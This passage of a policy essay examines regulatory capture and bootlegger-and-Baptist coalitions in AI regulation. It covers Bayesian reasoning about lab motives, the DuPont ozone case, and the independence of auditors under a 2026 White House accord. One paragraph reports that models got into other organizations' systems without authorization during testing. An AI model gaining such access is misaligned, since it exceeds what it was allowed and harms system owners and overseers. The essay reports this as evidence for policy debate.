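All three causes appear in a16z's discussion of state laws. Frazier says that AI could lower the cost of health care, education and transport, and the firm warns that China will gain if American rules conflict. The speakers also compare today's state laws with the trade disputes that nearly broke up the country in the 1780s. Frazier, who works at the University of Texas, seems sincere. Nothing in the discussion suggests that the firm paid for his opinion, so this looks like open cooperation between people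 who agree.

A less comfortable alliance may be forming in Europe. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* describes research by the same two campaign groups, which found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had increased their meetings with far-right members of the European Parliament. A spokesman for the research said this was largely because the far right supported the Commission's plans to deregulate. Meetings alone do not show what anyone agreed to, and companies naturally talk to politicians likely to vote their way.

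A coalition against a rule needs Baptists whose cause will still appeal to politicians after the next election, because legislators can introduce a new bill every year and the opponents have to keep winning. Unlike a coalition for a rule, it doesn't need Baptists to monitor enforcement, since there is nothing to enforce if the rule never passes.

Susan Dudley, an economist who worked on federal regulation under several presidents, finds in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that these coalitions exist under every administration, but that the moral arguments that win differ greatly. AI policy fits this pattern well. In May 2023, under President Biden, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. By March 2025, under President Trump, OpenAI was citing competition with China as a reason to override state laws. Companies were already using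 the China argument regularly before the administration changed, as experts told Wei and colleagues in early 2024.

OpenAI's change of emphasis could be opportunism, but it could also be ordinary persuasion, since anyone who wants something from a government will stress the reasons that government cares about. Safety advocates do the same when they tell Republicans that dangerous models threaten national security. A government can also use the security argument in ways its proponents didn't intend. In June 2026 the same administration cited security when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

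Dudley also observes that companies which generally favor less regulation often resist the removal of particular rules. Yandle's point about details applies here. A company that wants one national standard for its own sake should support a strict federal law that replaces the state laws, while one that only wants fewer duties will lose interest as the federal version gets stricter. The negotiations over preemption in the next Congress may show which of these each company wants.

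### Whether freedom to compete creates a rent

An accelerationist can reply that these comparisons are unfair, because a startup that is free to sell its product earns no rent from a government rule when anyone can enter the market and offer something better. On this view, Andreessen Horowitz is asking the government to leave its companies alone, not to shut down their competitors as a bootlegger would.

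The reply is largely right about rents. Suppose a safety test would cost each of several competing companies $10 million a year, and skipping it exposes the public to $30 million a year in expected harm from each company's product. If no law requires the test, all the companies skip it, and competition lowers prices until customers receive most of the $10 million. No company earns a lasting rent. But society still loses $20 million a year per company, because people who never bought the product bear the risk. The absence of rents therefore does not show that having no rules is good for the public. With fewer competitors, the companies would also keep more of the savings as profit.

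Some of the lobbying sought a government privilege, not just freedom to compete. Mistral, for example, wanted an exemption from duties that its rivals had to meet. A ban on state laws, by contrast, would free every AI company equally, so competition could erode the gains.

Accelerationists can also argue that regulators attract many kinds of rent-seekers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who might all press a central AI regulator for protection. This is a sensible application of Stigler's theory, and his examples of licensed occupations included two of those professions. The argument counts against giving a regulator broad power over what AI may do in the economy, but has little force against a law that deals only with catastrophic risks.

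*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that legislators who rush to regulate AI will have to depend on the dominant companies for expertise, and may end up with rules that suit those companies. That could happen. But if the companies mainly want to avoid costs, as most experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared, officials who depend on them will probably write rules that are too weak, and such rules would do little harm to startups.

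## Whether suspect motives are a reason to reject a rule

Suppose the worst accusations are true, and the frontier labs support safety laws only to make money. A critic might conclude that the laws must be bad. A more careful critic might accept that a particular law looks good but still prefer none, on the grounds that companies will eventually turn any law to their advantage. The six-premise accelerationist argument needs one of these inferences to get from the labs' conduct to rejecting AI safety rules.

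### What a supporter's motive can reveal

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim solely by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is poor evidence about benzene, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves. Similarly, a safety test will catch the same dangerous models whether a lab proposed it out of greed or fear.

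Motives can still be useful evidence when people can't check a rule for themselves. Even a legislator who reads an AI bill closely may be unable to tell whether its testing requirements would work, and has to rely partly on who supports it. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much that support should matter. Let G mean that a rule is good, in the sense of being better than no rule, and let S mean that a lab supports it:

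P(G | S) = P(S | G) P(G) / [P(S | G) P(G) + P(S | not G) P(not G)]

Suppose a rule is as likely to be good as bad, and the lab would back 30 percent of good rules and 60 percent of bad ones, because bad ones more often contain favors for it. Out of 100 good rules and 100 bad ones, the lab would back 30 good and 60 bad. Only 30 of those 90 rules are good, so the lab's support lowers the chance that a rule is good from one half to one third.

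The result reverses if the rule costs the lab more than its rivals. A lab that cared only about profit would rarely back such a rule, so a lab that does may know something about the danger or care about it. If the lab backs 20 of the good rules and 5 of the bad ones, its support raises the chance that a rule is good to 80 percent.

| Kind of rule | Good rules backed, of 100 | Bad rules backed, of 100 | Chance that a backed rule is good |
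|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the lab over its rivals | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Costs the lab more than its rivals | 20 | 5 | 80% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they illustrate why it may make sense to judge each of a lab's requests separately. Anthropic's call for a crackdown on distillation belongs nearer the top row, and Amodei's proposed speed limit nearer the bottom one, at least while Anthropic is in the lead.

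By the same calculation, an objection from someone who opposes nearly every rule is weak evidence that a rule is bad. If an investor would oppose 95 percent of bad AI rules and 90 percent of good ones, the investor's opposition lowers a 50 percent chance that a rule is good to about 49 percent.

A rule with only a one-in-three chance of being good can also be worth accepting. If a good rule benefits the public by 100 units and a bad one harms it by 20, the average result is a gain of 20 units.

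A supporter's motive matters less as people learn more about the rule. If independent engineers found that a safety test caught nine in ten dangerous models, a lab's hope of profiting from the test would hardly matter. The motive still matters when the lab is the only source of evidence, as when it describes what an unreleased model can do.

### Why the theories cannot settle whether AI is dangerous

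Neither Stigler's theory nor Yandle's takes account of how dangerous the regulated product is. Cotton dust harms workers' lungs whether or not a textile company profits from a limit on it.

By Bayes' rule, if a coalition of labs and safety advocates is equally likely to form whether a danger is real or imaginary, its existence shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger. If real dangers attract more sincere campaigners, making such a coalition more likely, its existence is slight evidence that the danger is real.

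The behavior of AI systems is better evidence of their risks than a chief executive's predictions. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during testing, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. These disclosures are more credible because they embarrass the labs and expose them to lawsuits, and because the owners of the affected systems can check them, even if, as a skeptic could say, the labs advertise them to win regulation. They show only that models can escape control in some circumstances, not how likely a catastrophe is.

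### Public goods and selfish supporters

Some useful rules may need support from bootleggers. A 2015 article in Regulation, the Cato Institute's magazine, makes this argument about public goods such as mosquito control, which benefit everyone in an area whether or not they pay. Private companies supply too little of these goods because people hope their neighbors will pay.

Economists often conclude that government should supply public goods instead, but the article points out that voters have a similar problem. Few people tell their representatives how much they value national defense, and a fighter jet on the Gulf Coast protects people in Alabama even if taxpayers in Montana paid for it. Each representative would rather spend the money on something that benefits only the home district. Veterans' groups and other "military Baptists" lobby for defense spending but are too weak to secure an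 adequate budget. Defense contractors and towns with military bases have more at stake and lobby harder. Their lobbying secures the military's funding but also leads to a good deal of waste.

The article applies the same reasoning to environmental rules. American carmakers supported the Obama administration's stricter fuel economy standards partly because they wanted one national standard instead of several state ones, and easier terms for light trucks, which were highly profitable. The article argues that a higher gasoline tax could have cut pollution more at lower cost. It leaves open whether bootleggers increase or reduce the amount of defense and clean air. The article is hardly a defense of regulation, since its main complaint is that freedom has almost no bootleggers.

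A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good too, since nobody can limit the benefit to those who helped bring it about. Suppose a strict safety law would be worth 100 but has only a 20 percent chance of passing without the labs' help, while a version weakened by the labs would be worth 60 and has a 50 percent chance. The weakened version has the higher expected value, 30 against 20. If the labs weakened it so much that it was worth only 30, its expected value would fall to 15, and safety advocates would do better to pursue the strict law without the labs' help.

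### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont backed the agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, a successful rule that it expected to profit from. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and aerosol cans. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science for years and in 1980 helped found an industry alliance that opposed further regulation.

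DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported international limits. The next year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production by half. But in early March 1988, DuPont told three U.S. senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

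James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that DuPont had a commercial strategy. CFCs had become a cheap, low-profit commodity, and DuPont expected to do well by selling substitutes at higher prices. An international agreement would also bind its foreign competitors, while an American law would mainly bind DuPont and its domestic rivals.

The Montreal Protocol worked. Countries have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and a UN-backed scientific assessment published in 2023 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic. Rejecting the protocol because DuPont stood to gain from it would have been a serious mistake.

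It is less clear that the protocol needed DuPont. Scientists, environmental groups and several governments had sought limits for years while the company resisted them, and its resistance probably caused some of the delay. DuPont's support made agreement easier at the end. Many of the profitable substitutes, however, were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

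AI differs from the ozone case because much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the labs, whereas scientists could measure ozone from satellites and ground stations without DuPont's permission. A safety law that gave outsiders access to the models would make the labs' motives matter less.

### Why the risk of capture led economists to deregulation

Stigler's followers often favored abolishing regulation rather than reforming it. If an industry has acquired a rule for its own benefit, abolishing the rule ends both the industry's rent and the waste the rule causes. For the reasons Stigler gave, better officials alone would change little. A government that has no power to keep companies out of a market also can't do so as a favor to an industry. Deregulation of airlines and trucking went well enough to make their argument persuasive.

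A captured rule can also be very hard to remove. The economist Gordon Tullock called this problem the transitional gains trap in a 1975 paper. Suppose a taxi license brings in an extra $10,000 a year and therefore sells for $200,000. Someone who buys it at that price earns only an ordinary return, but would lose the whole $200,000 if the city abolished licenses. The buyer will fight to keep the system even though the original owner took the profit.

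How much this should worry a legislator depends on the chance of capture and on how large and lasting the benefits and harms would be. Suppose that an AI safety rule would bring the public 60 units of benefit a year if it worked and 20 units of harm a year if the labs captured it. The rule would be worth adopting unless the chance of capture exceeded 75 percent. If the captured version would last three times as long as the working one, because its beneficiaries defended it, the cutoff would fall to 50 percent. Tullock's argument is therefore a reason to demand more from a proposed rule, but not to reject every rule that might be captured.

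Moss and Carpenter would abolish or completely replace a rule only if capture is strong. They compare the older approach to cardiologists who can describe heart failure but know no way to limit it except by killing the patient. Carpenter adds in his ProMarket essay that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation, though there may be other reasons to do so.

Their advice is more useful for an existing agency than for a proposed one. An old agency has a record that researchers can examine, and its survival may show that it has some resistance to industry. A new AI agency would have neither. Legislators could make the law expire after, say, five years unless they renewed it, which would weaken the transitional gains trap, but the labs could then end a good law by blocking its renewal. Having no AI law does not keep companies out of politics either, as the campaign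 to override state laws shows.

### Remedies and how they could fail

Governments have several ways to limit industry's influence over a captured agency without abolishing it. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 for dividing authority among multiple regulators. Each would have only part of the information about a company, so no single regulator could do it a large favor, and the company would have to make deals with all of them to get one.

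Moss and Carpenter warn that McCarty's work on complex industries weighs against dividing regulation among several agencies. If the government splits 60 people who can test a frontier model evenly among three agencies, each has 20, and all three may end up relying on the labs' own results. If each agency can block a release, a new company must also satisfy all three, which makes it more likely to fail. Dividing the work between federal testers and state officials who collect safety plans and incident reports would cause less trouble, because the states' work requires less technical skill.

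In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. A group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to take a company to court. If the agency quietly let a company off, the group would know and could take the company to court itself. Since companies might capture the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its role.

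This arrangement would be harder to run for AI. A regulator could not safely show every group the results of a test on biological weapons. Competition for the position would do little good if most candidates depended on donors with shares in the same lab. Daniel Schwarcz, who studied consumer representation for Moss and Carpenter's volume, found that it works best when the representatives share a purpose and have both expertise and legitimacy. A safety group and an association of startups could each claim to speak for the public, but one might ask for stricter tests and the other for cheaper ones. Giving both a place would be fairer, but they would often cancel each other out.

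Independent experts could reduce a regulator's dependence on the labs. Kwak favors academic advisory boards, and McCarty favors government careers that don't include jobs in the regulated industry. Carpenter cautions in ProMarket that universities increasingly rely on corporate and government money, so academics may have biases they don't notice. AI researchers also need models and computing power that the labs control. Legislators could require labs to provide access and could pay for the computing, but they would struggle to match the labs' salaries. Independent experts may also lack good ways to evaluate AI systems, since Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

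To counter cultural capture, Kwak also suggests that agencies employ internal critics, or "devil's advocates", to argue against the prevailing view. An AI agency could ask one critic to argue against approving a familiar lab's model and another to argue against delaying an unfamiliar company's. But colleagues may stop listening to people whose job is to object, or the head of the agency may pick mild critics. Requiring officials to answer each objection in writing would make the objections harder to ignore.

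None of these remedies helps much if an agency does nothing. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the costs and benefits of major rules that federal agencies propose. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz want it to review failures to regulate as well. They think the office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. But it answers to the president, so it is unlikely to press for AI rules that the president opposes. Its cost-benefit analysis would also vary widely with the estimated chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a rule that removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of it is worth $1 billion a year, but only $10 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000. Analysts who cannot tell which estimate is right could defend either action or inaction.

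### The outside auditors of 2026

These difficulties are relevant to a promise by six AI companies. On September 29, 2026, their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Mascellino describes its four layers as internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to a December Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire the auditor by December 31. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

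Each company will therefore choose its own auditor and presumably pay the bill. According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to the safest parts of the business, and still keep its promise. The auditors also have very few potential clients. A firm that earned equal fees from all six companies would lose a sixth of that income by offending one of them.

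An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random selection of plants, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and have other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. A pollution reading is also easier to check than an assessment of an AI model's risks.

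Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Those firms have had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, required independent board members to choose the auditor, and created a body to inspect audit firms. Under the AI accord, an independent board committee receives the auditors' reports, but no outside body inspects the auditors.

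More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with stricter terms. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish and their pay not to depend on their findings. They also want labs not to own evaluators or do other significant business with them. Each lab would use several evaluators and let them disclose their disagreements. This applies the idea of divided authority without needing several agencies, though a lab could still quote whichever evaluator gave the most favorable assessment.

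Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR, a nonprofit, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But it still selects its evaluators, and another of them is Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a partnership in December 2025 to help companies adopt Anthropic's models. Unless that business has become insignificant, Accenture appears to fail the open letter's test. If, as Bass claims, some of METR's money comes from a foundation that holds Anthropic shares, that is a less direct concern. A ban on equity would not cover such a grant, although the letter also asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

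A weak audit system could serve the labs in two ways. First, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system might protect AI companies more than people. A lab could, for example, use a favorable report to argue that no safety law was necessary. Second, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the accord says the government may eventually write into law. Sacks predicted much the same sequence for the proposed industry body modeled on FINRA. If the standards become law, newcomers will have to meet requirements that their largest competitors wrote.

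Some of the people asking for stricter rules on auditors would profit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by a technology auditor, says that proper rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. In Yandle's terms, Desai and this auditor could both be bootleggers. Their complaint about the accord is still correct, and anyone can confirm it by reading the two-page text. Their commercial interest matters more when they propose a remedy. Desai suggests accreditation where appropriate, which might favor established audit firms over nonprofits that know more about frontier models. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would reduce the labs' influence without requiring accreditation.
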